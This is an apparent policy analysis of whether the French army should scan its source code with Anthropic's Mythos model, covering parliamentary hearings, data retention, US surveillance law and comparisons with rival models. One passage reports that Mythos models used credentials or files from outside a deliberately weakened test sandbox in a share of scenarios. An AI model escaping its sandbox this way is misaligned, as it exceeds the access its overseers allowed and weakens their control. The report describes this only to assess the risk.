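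The gains are likely to be larger with old code, judging by the flaws that remained in Firefox for 15 or 20 years. But the scan would be harder, because Mozilla's method depends on running the program thousands of times, and software for a radar or a gun may run properly only on the equipment it was built for. Without a realistic simulator, the model could only read the code and guess at flaws, and engineers would have to check the guesses by hand.

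Isolation from the internet makes a flaw harder to reach, as Firefox's inner layers do, but isolated systems still receive updates, maps and spare parts. Isolation also delays repairs, because somebody has to carry the new software to each machine.

Weapons are the hardest case because an army would have to retest a fire-control system before trusting it again, whereas a browser company can ship a repair within days. The list of flaws would be dangerous to hold during that time. But commanders who know of a flaw can at least disconnect the affected equipment or avoid using the faulty function. Even a repair that takes two years would be ready before the war Naëgelen described.

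It is better to scan a weapon's software before deploying it. Strubel told the inquiry that finding and repairing flaws faster would still leave defenders at a disadvantage, and that AI analysis should be part of software development, so that fewer flaws are released. Mozilla likewise plans to scan each change as its programmers submit it. The security case for doing this conflicts with Mensch's worry about dependence, because a development process that uses Mythos to check every change would come to need it every day.

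### Scanning only the shared parts

Much of the software an army runs is public. Military systems, like civilian ones, use components such as the Linux operating system, the encryption library OpenSSL and the database PostgreSQL, and Anthropic's list of published flaws includes flaws in all three. Scanning them with Mythos reveals nothing about the army, and Anthropic already does this for free. The army benefits from each repair as soon as it installs the new version.

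TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic had Claude examine 25 large open-source projects for code that outsiders could reach unnecessarily. In OpenSSH, the standard tool for logging in to a distant machine, anyone could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before the program checked whether the server allowed that code to be used. The maintainers' fix put about a fifth of the code out of reach of people who have not logged in, which protects every OpenSSH user who updates, including military users.

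To benefit, the army has to know which components it uses and where. Strubel said that neither the state nor companies have a complete map of their software. Such a map will soon matter more, because under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will normally wait only 30 days after a repair appears before publishing full technical details, though it may wait longer where installation is unusually complex. Even if the army refuses to use Mythos, it will have to keep up with the flaws Mythos finds in software made by others.

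Scanning only shared parts would miss code written specifically for military use, such as the programs that guide a missile or pass orders between headquarters. It would also miss the army's own changes to public software and the way it connects the pieces. Claude found 61 combinations of settings that weakened protections applied before login, but a scan of the public code can't show which settings a French command post uses. A foreign intelligence service would value flaws in the army's own code and settings most, because outside maintainers are unlikely to find and repair them by chance. The army should still take the free repairs to shared code, but it would need a scanner it was willing to use on the rest.

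## How French and EU authorities have responded

French authorities already have a way of deciding which foreign technology the state can use for sensitive work, and it is more open to American products than Mensch was. Strubel, the head of ANSSI, explained it to the inquiry on 30 April 2026 and discussed it again before the National Assembly's defence committee on 13 May, the day after Mensch's hearing. ANSSI is a purely defensive agency that reports to the prime minister's defence and security secretariat. It sets security requirements for the state's computer systems, so its opinion of a foreign scanner would matter a lot.

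### Strubel's test for foreign technology

According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, Strubel told the inquiry that France should consider what leverage a foreign state has over it, whatever that state currently intends. A foreign law may give authorities access to French data with no means of appeal, and export controls may let a government cut off a digital service, which he called a kill switch. He said the United States is formally an ally, but some technologies commit France for 20 or 30 years, and nobody can guarantee that today's alliances will last that long.

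The result of this test depends on the technology. In cloud computing, Strubel accepts foreign technology as long as a European company operates it. ANSSI's SecNumCloud qualification for cloud services, which has 1,200 checks, is based on this principle. One qualified service, S3NS, uses Google's technology, but the French defence company Thales runs it. French engineers can read the source code of each update and test it. Google has no access to customers' data and plays no part in daily operations, so it can't stop the service. For 5G mobile networks, however, Strubel concluded that France has to exclude some suppliers, because the supplier has to work directly on the network after selling it.

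Strubel did not apply the test to Mythos, but it would probably rule out using the model on army code for now, as Mensch wanted. Users send their code to Anthropic or an American cloud company with no European operator in between, which resembles the 5G case.

Mensch named no condition that would make a scan acceptable. But by Strubel's reasoning, the army could consider scanning its code if a European company ran Mythos on machines that Anthropic couldn't access. That would require Anthropic to hand over a copy of the model.

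At the defence committee, Strubel warned against systematically excluding certain suppliers and called digital autarky an illusion, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 67* (2026). He spoke a day after Mensch testified but probably wasn't replying to him. Strubel mentioned neither Mensch nor Mythos, and he was discussing how to persuade other EU countries to adopt French ideas about cloud and 5G security. As the 5G case shows, he does not object to excluding a supplier after studying the particular risk.

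Strubel also told the inquiry that switching to European suppliers is rarely free and rarely brings equivalent performance, though he thought it a worthwhile investment. He added that ANSSI doesn't adjust its security judgements to promote French products. He compared this to aviation, where some officials check that Airbus and Boeing aircraft are safe and different officials support Airbus. Under this approach, ANSSI could recommend a French scanner because France controls it, while admitting that it finds fewer flaws.

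### The risk of relying on one scanner

Strubel sees a danger in dominant products even when no government interferes with them. He told the inquiry that buyers of security software tend to pick whatever ranks well in a chart by the research firm Gartner, because that feels safer for the person making the choice. European products rarely appear in the chart, although ANSSI's list of qualified products is mostly French or European. When many buyers do this, they all end up with the same product. Shortly before the 2024 Paris Olympics, a faulty update to the market leader paralysed millions of computers worldwide. France suffered relatively little, partly because it relied less on that product.

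On 13 May he extended the warning to AI, saying that organisations that rush to deploy the same models everywhere could create weaknesses throughout the digital world that appear only later. He was talking about AI systems in general, but his point also applies to scanners. If every army and software company used Mythos, the flaws it missed would remain in all their code, and an attacker with a different model could look for them.

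An army that used only Mistral's scanner would have the same problem. Strubel's reasoning favours using several scanners from different developers, which also protects against losing one of them. For army code, though, his test for foreign leverage would limit the choice to models that France or a European operator could run.

Strubel was less impressed by Mythos than the deputies were. He considered it a milestone in a predictable trend and said other developers had already reached comparable levels, though ANSSI had no access to the model and he was relying on second-hand accounts. Mensch said much the same twelve days later, but Strubel is a more disinterested witness because he had no product to sell.

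A better scanner would also do little to fix flaws that the state already knows about. At the defence committee, deputies asked Strubel about a break-in at the agency that issues French identity documents. An outside expert said he had reported two critical flaws there long before the attack, and that one was still open a week after it. Strubel replied that correcting flaws is harder than finding them, because the state runs thousands of applications built in very different ways. Automated scanning could still help ANSSI cover more systems, since it can carry out only about 50 security audits a year and reserves them for the most critical ones.

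### Compulsory AI checks

Latombe, the inquiry's chair, asked Strubel whether ANSSI would use AI to test products before certifying them. Strubel said it should, and that he could imagine a future EU rule requiring AI tools to analyze every digital product before it goes on sale. He warned that this could create a new technological dependence, depending on which companies could supply the tools.

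Such a rule could build on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which makes manufacturers responsible for the security of digital products and will require them to list the products' software components. Adding an AI scan would catch some flaws before customers, including armies, installed the product.

A legal requirement to scan software would also make losing access to the scanner much more serious. At present, a company that loses access to Mythos can still sell its software, perhaps with more flaws in it. If the law required a scan and only American models met the standard, a decision in Washington could keep new European products off the European market. The EU would then be imposing on its own companies the kind of dependence on a foreign tool that Mensch worried about for the army.

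Strubel thought European developers could quickly reach comparable performance in finding and repairing flaws, though he didn't name any. The EU could reduce the risk by accepting any scanner that passed a common test, instead of requiring the best one on the market. It would then need a public body to run the test, like the independent European test bench that Campus Cyber has proposed.

### What the armed forces have said

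On 10 June, Naëgelen, the cyberdefence commander, told the defence committee that AI could help to secure military code. This is the closest the military has come to addressing the question in these hearings. In the Assemblée nationale transcript, he doesn't mention Mythos or say whether the models used have to be French. On 12 June, the US government had foreign access to Mythos 5 suspended.

Naëgelen was ANSSI's deputy head from 2021 to 2025, so he knows well how Strubel assesses foreign suppliers. But he announced no rule on which models may read army code, and no deputy asked him for one. The committee asked that day about satellites, recruitment, disinformation and a breach of the government's messaging service. AMIAD's public accounts of its work with Mistral contain no such rule either. The ministry may have a classified rule, or may consider its usual practice of keeping non-European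 software away from sensitive tasks sufficient.

Any rule would have to cover defence companies as well as the army's own programmers, because the companies write much of the software in weapons. A manufacturer with a Claude Enterprise subscription could submit a French radar's software to Mythos without involving the military, unless its contract or secrecy rules forbade it.

The ministry could prevent this through its oversight of suppliers. Naëgelen described a large programme to improve suppliers' security, in which the defence procurement agency deals with arms manufacturers while the DRSD, a military security service, helps with classified contracts. These bodies could tell suppliers which scanners they may use and on which code. Naëgelen presented the programme as protection against hackers who attack the army through its suppliers, but didn't say whether it covers the suppliers' own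 use of AI.

### The ministers' hearing

Two ministers gave the government's general position to the inquiry on 20 May, eight days after Mensch's testimony. David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, defined sovereignty as the ability to make one's own laws, and said it was not autarky. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026), he wanted France to guard against foreign laws, sudden cut-offs and steep price rises by suppliers it cannot replace. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, said it was somewhat unrealistic to imagine total technological independence in every sector.

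Neither minister's opening statement mentioned Mythos or army code, but Amiel said that AI must not open "un nouveau front de dépendance" (a new front of dependence). He thought the government had weeks or even days to act, because officials were already using consumer AI tools without permission because they worked well. His solution was an assistant for civil servants that uses Mistral's models and runs on a cloud service with ANSSI's SecNumCloud qualification. About 10,000 officials were testing it, and he planned to extend it across the state during 2026.

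Amiel's comments on video calls show that he thinks a good replacement should come before a ban. He said the state can forbid officials to use Microsoft Teams and Zoom in 2027 because it has built Visio, which he considers just as good. More than 200,000 officials already had it. He feared offering sovereign tools that nobody would use.

By that reasoning, the army should have a good French scanner before it forbids Mythos, or its programmers and contractors may be tempted to use an American model secretly. Mensch wanted to rule out Mythos immediately. The comparison with Zoom only partly supports Amiel's position, because the state can tolerate Zoom for another year more easily than it can take back a missile's source code sent abroad.

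The state has been less strict about foreign tools in domestic intelligence, another core function. Chatelain, who wrote the inquiry's report, pressed the ministers about Palantir, the American data-analysis company. Amiel replied that the interior ministry had signed a contract with Palantir in 2016, in the context of the terrorist attacks. The domestic intelligence service started a project in 2019 to replace Palantir's tool with a French one, but it renewed the contract in December 2025, as the deputy Emmanuel Fernandes pointed out at Strubel's hearing on 13 May. Chatelain said that Germany had meanwhile chosen a French product, from the company ChapsVision.

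This is better evidence for Mensch's claim about dependence than any he offered. An intelligence service adopted an American tool in an emergency and still relied on it nearly ten years later, even though the government wanted to replace it and a French company sold an alternative. But a single scan would be easier to give up than a system that officers use every day.

Amiel also described purchasing rules that would affect any contract for a scanner. Under a circular of 5 February 2026, the state is to prefer sovereign products, and to share or buy existing tools before building its own. Each ministry must also draw up a plan this year to end critical dependencies in seven areas, including AI and antivirus software. These rules strongly favor a French or European scanner but do not ban an American one.

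The government is also working with Germany on a definition of a European digital service, which could allow European buyers to favour such services openly. Le Hénanff said France had proposed criteria such as where a company is headquartered, how many of its staff work in Europe and how much value it creates there. Chatelain noticed that the list left out who owns the shares. That omission would suit Mistral, which is headquartered in France, because a growing share of its investors are outside the country.

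### Lemoine's red lines

On 23 June, Lemoine asked a question about ENISA's access to Mythos that was more specific than anything the deputies had asked in the hearings. Lemoine wanted to know France's position in the talks, what red lines it was setting on what the tool could examine, and how far it had got with a sovereign alternative.

She accepted that finding flaws before attackers do would protect citizens. But she objected that a foreign company subject to American law would learn the country's vulnerabilities by examining its sensitive systems, and she cited Palantir as a precedent. Asking for red lines is more practical than Mensch's refusal because it lets France treat a public website differently from a weapons system.

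Her example of a French alternative was weaker. She named Orasio, a start-up founded in 2025 that has raised €16 million, all from European investors. AMIAD had chosen Orasio for a trial of its video analysis software with the armed forces. Orasio may well be a good sovereign supplier, but that software can't replace a tool that searches source code.

Lemoine asked an oral question, which a minister normally answers aloud in the chamber. The Assembly's web page says that the question was put to the government in a sitting, but in late August it still showed no reply. Strubel's evidence to the inquiry offers a partial answer. He said that vital companies, such as electricity suppliers, must use SecNumCloud services if they put critical systems in the cloud, and should keep sensitive data from their other systems out of places where foreign law applies. He didn't say whether the government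 treats source code as sensitive data. If it does, the same principle would stop these companies from sending their code to Anthropic.

### The inquiry's report

The inquiry adopted its report on 8 July, less than a month after Washington's order to Anthropic. According to the Assemblée nationale record of the meeting, Latombe told his colleagues that the order had turned the kill switch from a hypothesis into a reality. The suspension took place on 12 June, although Theatrum Belli dates it to 12 July, four days after Latombe spoke.

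*Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026) contains 18 recommendations and 29 proposals. Presenting it to the commission, Chatelain said six months had been too short to examine cyberattacks in depth. She then described measures on suppliers, contracts and infrastructure, but did not propose a rule on whether a foreign AI may scan military code.

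Some of her proposals would still affect the choice of scanner. She suggested that the state hold golden shares in Mistral and ChapsVision, which she said were becoming essential partners for it. A golden share lets its holder block certain decisions, in this case mainly those about who owns the company. The state would no longer have to rely on Mensch's assurance that Mistral turns down takeover offers, but Mistral would still need American chips.

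Chatelain also wanted all public software contracts to include escrow, which requires the supplier to make available whatever the software needs to keep working if the supplier fails. For an AI scanner, that would have to include the trained model. Mistral already installs models on customers' machines, so it could probably agree. Anthropic doesn't give out the Mythos model, so a strict escrow requirement would exclude Anthropic without naming it or mentioning its nationality. The wording would matter, because a supplier that obeys a government order to suspend its service hasn't failed in the ordinary sense.

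The report also proposes requiring open-source software in public contracts by 2030. Vincent Thiébaut, a deputy who has worked with such software, objected that it doesn't guarantee independence. Users still need a contractor or their own engineers to change and update it, and he said maintenance remains expensive. The army would face the same difficulty if it downloaded an open-weight model and turned it into a code scanner. It would own a working copy but need skilled people to run and improve it, and it already struggles to keep them.

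The inquiry's figures on electricity support Mensch's warning. France's grid operator has reserved 15 gigawatts of connections for data centres. Chatelain said that only 1.4 gigawatts of this was for European companies, while big American cloud companies had 2 and other non-European companies had 2.5. Investors who had not said who would use the computing power held another 9, and she expected most of that to go to American companies because they can pay for it.

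She proposed a moratorium on data centres that benefit non-European companies. The moratorium could hurt Mistral as well as help it, because some projects, such as Campus IA, are meant to serve both Mistral and the large cloud companies.

The commission of inquiry proposed much of the economic policy Mensch had asked for, including a preference for European suppliers. It also proposed a golden share, which he hadn't requested. The government doesn't have to adopt these proposals.

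### ENISA's access to Mythos

While French deputies were debating red lines, the European Commission was negotiating with Anthropic over ENISA's access to Mythos. They had not settled the terms when Lemoine wrote her question. Some news reports in June said that ENISA already had access, but she may have written before they appeared, since her count of Mythos users predates the June expansion of Glasswing. The American order of 12 June applied to all foreign nationals, so if ENISA had access by then, it probably lost some or all of it that month. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 in September 2026, the first firm date for its access.

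By then some American organisations already had Mythos 5.1, so ENISA was probably using an older model, at least for a time. A supplier or its government can put European users at a disadvantage this way without cutting off their access.

France still has to decide what its army should do, even though ENISA has access to Mythos, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Strubel told the defence committee that closer European cooperation had to preserve those national powers. ENISA can learn what Mythos is good at and share this with national agencies such as ANSSI, which had no access of its own in April. France could then judge the model's abilities without sending it any military code.

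The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. At the ministers' hearing in May, Latombe said the Commission had just postponed a package of laws on technological sovereignty for the third time. An American official had reportedly warned that presenting the package would be grounds for higher tariffs. Le Hénanff declined to comment on threats.

ENISA also has access to OpenAI's models, which gives it some protection against the monoculture that Strubel described. Models from two developers are unlikely to miss exactly the same flaws, and if ENISA had a commercial dispute with one developer, it could still use the other's models. But both companies are American, so the US government could restrict access to both at once.

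## What a provider can learn from scanning code

An army that scanned its code with Mythos would have to send the code to Anthropic or to an American cloud company. How much that company could learn depends on which parts of the scan it runs, what it stores afterwards, and who can force it to hand over the data.

### What each step sends out

The simplest way to scan code with Mythos is Claude Security, Anthropic's hosted scanner. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, a customer first connects up to eight repositories, which store code and the history of its changes. If the repositories are on the customer's own server, the customer has to let Anthropic's machines connect to it from outside. The service therefore can't scan code on a network with no internet connection, where an army keeps its most sensitive software. Customers may submit only code they own and have every right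 to scan, so an arms manufacturer may not submit code owned by the ministry or a subcontractor.

Claude reads the repositories and writes a threat model, which describes how the software is deployed, who can reach it and which risks its owner has accepted. The customer can correct the threat model and add documents such as plans of the system. These corrections and documents make the findings more accurate, but they also give the provider information that isn't in the code.

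The provider's software splits a file into tokens, short pieces of text that the model handles as numbers. Mensch told the inquiry that a token might be a few letters of a word and that the numbers run from 0 to 65,000 (Assemblée nationale). The provider can still read the code because it has the table for turning the numbers back into text.

The agent, the software that lets the model open files and run programs, sends each file to the model along with instructions and the results so far. The model retains nothing between requests, so the agent has to resend the earlier material each time. During a long scan, the provider may receive the same file dozens of times.

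In scans like those Anthropic's researchers ran, the agent then tests its guesses by running the program. If the provider hosts the agent, the provider needs a working copy of the program and any data it requires. If the agent runs on the customer's computers, the provider gets only what the agent reports, such as error messages from a crash.

Anthropic offers a plugin for customers who want to avoid its hosted agents. The plugin uses whichever models the customer's account includes, and these may not include Mythos. The model still runs on the provider's machines, so every file the agent reads leaves the customer's network.

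An agent on the army's computers could also send the provider data that nobody meant to share. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate an agent from the rest of the machine. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The models could solve most of those scenarios only by escaping, so an ordinary scan should produce fewer such cases. But developers often leave passwords in source code, and an agent that reads one sends it to the provider with the rest of the file.

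### How long Anthropic keeps the data

By default, Anthropic stores everything customers send to Mythos and everything it writes back for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company does this to catch misuse that shows up only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and no single request would look alarming.

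Employees can't normally read the stored material. If an automated system flags something as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic has also ruled out using the data to train future models, according to Quartz (2026).

Anthropic keeps the data for at least thirty days. It keeps data longer for a safety investigation or when the law requires it, according to its *Covered Models*. Its standard business terms, set out in *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, allow it to keep flagged requests and answers for up to two years and safety-check scores for up to seven. If an engineer clicks the thumbs-down button on a bad answer, Anthropic stores the associated data for five years.

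These exceptions are more likely to affect a security scan than most other work. Anthropic monitors for people developing cyberattacks, and a scan that writes an exploit for a command system looks a lot like an attack in development. Anthropic presumably makes allowances for customers it has vetted, but army code is still more likely than office correspondence to set off an alert. A human reviewer could then see the code, and Anthropic could store it for longer.

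Eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program that already had a zero-retention agreement can keep it for Mythos 5.2 and avoid the 30-day store, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic plans to replace this temporary exception with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software will still search the data for misuse, but alerts will go to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's reviewers (Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*).

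Claude Security doesn't support zero retention. It tracks each flaw until someone fixes it, so it has to store its findings for much longer than a month. If the army took two years to fix a flaw in a weapon, a description of that flaw could stay on Anthropic's systems the whole time. The history of each finding would also show how quickly the army fixes its software, which an attacker could use to estimate how long a newly discovered flaw is likely to stay useful.

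### Why the list of flaws can be worth more than the code

An attacker who steals 10 million lines of source code still has to search it for a way in, and the list of flaws contains the results of that search. For each flaw, Claude Security gives the file and line numbers, how an attacker would reach and exploit it, the conditions the attack needs, and an estimate of the likely impact (Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*). A thousand such findings would take up far less space than the code and be much easier to smuggle out.

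A customer can dismiss a finding as an "accepted risk", meaning that the flaw exists but the owner has decided to live with it. These findings would be especially useful to an attacker, who could expect the flaws to last.

The rest of the list loses its value as the army repairs the flaws. Stolen code can stay useful for decades, because it may show how a radar distinguishes a missile from a decoy, or at what point a jammer stops working. An enemy would still know this after a software update. The army would need to guard the list most closely in the months after a scan, but it would need to guard the code for as long as the weapon was in service.

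Someone who stole the code and had a good scanner could also produce a list of its flaws. That list would probably differ from the army's, since two scans by Claude Security can return different results. But some flaws would appear in both, and the thief might find others that the army missed.

### What it costs to read 10 million lines

Mensch told the inquiry that one of Mistral's models costs €1 per million input tokens and €3 per million output tokens, and that a line of code is about 100 tokens. By those figures, the model could read 10 million lines, or about a billion tokens, once for about €1,000.

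His figure of 100 tokens a line is probably too high for reading code, because he was estimating how much code an AI agent could write for €30 a day. In 2025 Anthropic said a million tokens could hold more than 75,000 lines of code, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Sonnet 4 Receives Massive Update to Support 1M Tokens*. That implies about 13 tokens a line, though the number varies with the programming language and the model.

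Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, much more than the price in Mensch's example. But at 13 tokens a line, 10 million lines are only about 133 million tokens, so reading them once would cost around $1,070. The lower token count almost offsets the higher price. Even at 100 tokens a line, one reading would cost $8,000.

A thorough scan costs more than a single reading because the agent rereads files, reasons about them and runs tests. Suppose it reads the equivalent of the whole 10-million-line code base 100 times and writes a billion tokens. At 13 tokens a line, Mythos 5.2 would cost just under $150,000, which a defence ministry can easily afford. Until the end of December 2026, Anthropic is giving eligible business customers up to $25,000 a month in free scanning, enough to read the code base 23 times.

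The army's main constraint is therefore the risk of exposing its code. The low price of scanning also makes exposure more serious, since a thief with access to a comparable model could scan the stolen code just as cheaply.

### What American law can reach

Anthropic can promise to protect its customers' code, but it still has to obey valid American orders to hand the code over. French officials worry mainly about the Cloud Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

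The Cloud Act, passed in 2018, mostly concerns criminal investigations. It requires providers of communications, storage and computing services to hand over data they control, even if they keep it outside the United States. Investigators still need legal authority, which for the content of communications generally means a judge's warrant based on probable cause. The act applies to any such provider under American jurisdiction, which can include a European company with enough business in the United States. Mistral might qualify because it exports there.

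A provider can ask a judge to cancel or narrow an order that conflicts with foreign law. The act created a special procedure for such objections, but only for countries that have an agreement with the United States, as the United Kingdom has had since 2019.

An army has more to fear from Section 702 of FISA than from American prosecutors, who are unlikely to need French missile code as evidence of a crime. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008 for a limited period and has had to renew since, allows the US government to collect intelligence on foreigners outside the United States and to compel American communications providers to help. A special court reviews the programme's rules but doesn't approve each target. Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to American defence or foreign policy, so a list of weaknesses in an ally's weapons could qualify.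 In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that have to help, and it probably now includes AI companies that handle customers' requests.

Deleting data quickly is a better defence against the Cloud Act than against section 702, because with a warrant the government can get only what the provider still has. Under section 702, the government can have a provider collect a target's communications as they arrive, so a zero-retention agreement wouldn't prevent the collection. In either case, secrecy rules may stop the provider from telling the customer about it.

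Strubel told the inquiry under oath that foreign powers already use such laws against France, but he gave no example (Assemblée nationale). If the US government used them against an ally's army and the news got out, it would be damaged politically and American AI companies would lose foreign customers. A routine request is therefore improbable, but these consequences would be less of a deterrent in a serious dispute, when the information would be most valuable.

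### Why encryption doesn't solve the problem

Encryption protects a file on a disk or on its way across a network. But as Strubel explained, a cloud service has to decrypt data to process it, so the key must be in the cloud with the data, and the provider can access both. The same is true of a scanner, because the model has to read the unencrypted code. Methods exist for computing on data that stays encrypted, but they are far too slow for a large language model.

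Customers who manage their own keys are still better off, because they can make stored data unreadable by withdrawing the key, and someone who steals a disk can't read the data on it. But Anthropic's monitoring software must be able to read the data to search it for misuse, even when the data is in the customer's own cloud account.

Confidential computing is meant to protect data during processing. The processor keeps the data in a sealed area of memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, where the cloud company's staff should not be able to see it. The chip also produces a signed statement of what software is running, called an attestation, which the customer can check before sending anything. Nvidia has built this feature into its AI chips since the H100 generation, so a cloud company can use it for large models.

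Strubel said confidential computing was not yet reliable or widely applicable enough to remove the need to trust the provider. TEE.fail, an attack that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published in October 2025, supports his view. They attached inexpensive equipment to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD's protected systems. They could then forge attestations, which also undermined the protection on Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the server. A hacker abroad would struggle to get that access, but the data centre's owner, which confidential computing is meant to shut out, already has it.

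Even if the technology worked perfectly, Anthropic could not check how customers use Mythos without giving some of its own software access to what they send.

### The unauthorised access in April

Outsiders can also gain access without a court order. A small group used Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. Quartz reported that Anthropic investigated and concluded that the breach was confined to an outside contractor's systems.

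The group gained use of the model, but nothing in Quartz's account suggests that it read other customers' code. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the data Anthropic stores, though it better supports the concern that a contractor can be the weak point, even for a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. An army that used Mythos would have to ask which contractors and employees could access its code.

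A French supplier would face the same question. Strubel told the inquiry that the attacks ANSSI handles increasingly come through the victim's software suppliers and IT contractors. Keeping the code in France would give the army more power to inspect those companies, but it wouldn't make them secure.

### Four ways to run the scanner

The army could choose where the model runs, although only some of the options include Mythos.

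| Arrangement | What leaves the army's control | Who could have to hand it over | Available for Mythos? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | Code and findings, plus the threat model if the army uses the hosted scanner | Anthropic | Yes, for vetted organisations or through Claude Security |
| European region of an American cloud | Code and findings, stored in Europe | The cloud company, and Anthropic if it has access | Vetted organisations can use American clouds, but Anthropic doesn't promise a European location |
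| SecNumCloud operator | Code and findings, held by a European company | The operator, under French and European law | No |
| Open-weight model on an isolated network | Nothing, unless someone carries it out | No outside company | No |

Moving from Anthropic's service to an American cloud changes who holds the data. Anthropic says that Amazon keeps the retained data of customers who use its Bedrock service, and Google's customers have a similar assurance. In June, Amazon warned that the data would leave its security boundary, in an announcement quoted on Hacker Neus, a copy of a programmers' forum, but the terms seem to have changed since then. Under "Claude Platform on AWS", which also runs through Amazon, Anthropic still handles the retained data itself.

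Storing data in a European data centre gives little protection from the Cloud Act, which depends on who controls the data, not where it is. Strubel argued that a service is either protected from foreign law or it isn't. He criticised schemes that give cloud services an overall sovereignty score, because a service can score well while remaining fully exposed to foreign law.

SecNumCloud deals with that exposure by requiring a European operator, but it doesn't hide the data from that operator. Strubel said that it requires the operator to protect the data from everyone else, so the army would still have to trust that company. This may take little extra trust if the operator is a defence company such as Thales. General Dominique Luzeaux, a French officer working for NATO, named OVHcloud, Outscale and Scaleway as other providers with qualified services (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n°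 7* (2026)). Any of them could host a French or open-weight scanner on suitable machines.

If the army ran an open-weight model on an isolated network, it would keep both the code and the list, but it would depend on open-source software to run the model. Luzeaux warned that few users can check all such code, and that a small group of Russian programmers at the technology company Yandex maintains some widely used components. A sabotaged component would have trouble sending secrets out of the isolated network, but it could still make the scanner overlook certain flaws. The army would therefore need to test the scanner on code with known vulnerabilities.

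Isolation also doesn't stop the army's own people from leaking the list of flaws. The engineers who repair the flaws have to be able to read it, and somebody could copy it onto a memory stick.

### What the secrecy rules allow

French law already rules out most of these options for classified code. A government instruction, IGI 1300, covers national defence secrets, which since 2021 have had two levels, *Secret* and *Très Secret*. Only people with a recognised security clearance and a reason to see the information may access it, and they may handle it only on computer systems that the responsible authority has approved for that level. Giving it to anyone else can be a crime.

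Neither Anthropic's ordinary service nor the European region of an American cloud meets those conditions, and a SecNumCloud qualification doesn't by itself authorise an operator to handle classified data. The army would have to run the scanner inside a system approved for secrets, so in practice it would need a model it can install there. Luzeaux told the inquiry that when he led the ministry's digital agency from 2021 to 2023, it was working on clouds for restricted and secret information. Those clouds would be natural places to install the model.

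"Restricted" here refers to *Diffusion Restreinte*, a marking for sensitive information that isn't classified. Information with this marking also requires an approved system, but the rules are less demanding than those for classified information. The ministry has the most freedom with routine code that has no marking.

Mensch didn't distinguish between these categories, but his warning matters mainly for unclassified software. The ministry has plenty of ordinary programs. Luzeaux's agency managed systems for personnel, fuel supplies, and the ministry's hotels and restaurants, and scanning the hotel booking software with Mythos probably wouldn't endanger national defence.

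The fuel system is a harder case. Its code might carry no secrecy marking, but a tested list of ways to shut the system down during a war would need much more protection than the code. If the ministry decided the list was secret, the scan would have created a French military secret on the servers of a company not cleared to hold it.

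## Whether other models can find the same flaws

The army would have little reason to send its code to Anthropic if a model it could install on its own machines found the same flaws as Mythos. Mensch told the inquiry that such models already existed. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, he said that Mistral's models could find all the vulnerabilities that people had credited to Mythos. He added that another American competitor and some Chinese developers had models that did exactly the same thing. He said the ability had been growing linearly and predictably for six months, at every developer at the same time.

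Because Mensch said "all", a single flaw that Mistral's models miss would refute his claim. The Decoder left that word out when it reported him as saying that Mistral's models or Chinese ones could find the same vulnerabilities. The word "cited" narrows the claim, because as of May Anthropic had publicly described only a small part of the thousands of flaws it was counting.

Mensch gave the deputies no test results. Three days later, The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026) reported that it wasn't clear how a Mistral model would compare with Mythos.

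### Recognising, finding and exploiting a flaw

Mensch's claim conflates three abilities. A model may recognise a flaw when given the faulty function, a short block of code that does one job. It may find the flaw unaided among thousands of files. It may also write a working exploit. Many models can recognise flaws that they could neither find nor exploit by themselves.

The best-known attempt to reproduce Mythos's results mostly tested whether other models could recognise a flaw when shown the code containing it. Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding flaws, described the attempt in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Within days of Anthropic's announcement, AISLE cut out the function containing the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, gave it to eight small or cheap models, told them its input came from the network, and asked them to assess it. All eight found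 the overflow, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Another was Codestral 2508, a Mistral model for programmers, so there was public evidence a month before Mensch testified that a Mistral model could recognise one of Mythos's most famous finds.

Codestral did badly on a harder flaw, which had been in OpenBSD, another operating system, for 27 years. OpenBSD tracks which numbered parts of a message have arrived, and it decides which of two numbers comes first by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign. If the numbers are about 2 billion apart, the result overflows and the sign flips. An attacker who picks the right number can therefore pass two checks that should never both succeed. The system then deletes every entry in a list and tries to write to an entry that isn't there. Only one of the eight models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole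 sequence. Fort gave Codestral a D because it misread the comparison.

That contradicts Mensch's "all", at least for one Mistral model on one attempt. Mistral had newer models by May, and he may have meant those, but he didn't name any.

The eight successes on FreeBSD are also weak evidence that the models could find a new flaw. AISLE already knew which function was faulty and left out the rest of the operating system. Some of its prompts contained hints, such as a suggestion to think about numbers wrapping around. A penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) criticised the study for this in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. Fort accepts that the models would do no better in an unaided scan. He argues that a well-designed system would narrow the search to such functions anyway, but its ability to do so would also need testing.

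Tests run after Anthropic published its explanation of the FreeBSD flaw are even less reliable. A model trained after April 2026 may have been trained on that explanation, and an agent with an internet connection can look it up. The models AISLE tested were probably too old to have been trained on it, but Mistral's current flagship, released in October, is recent enough.

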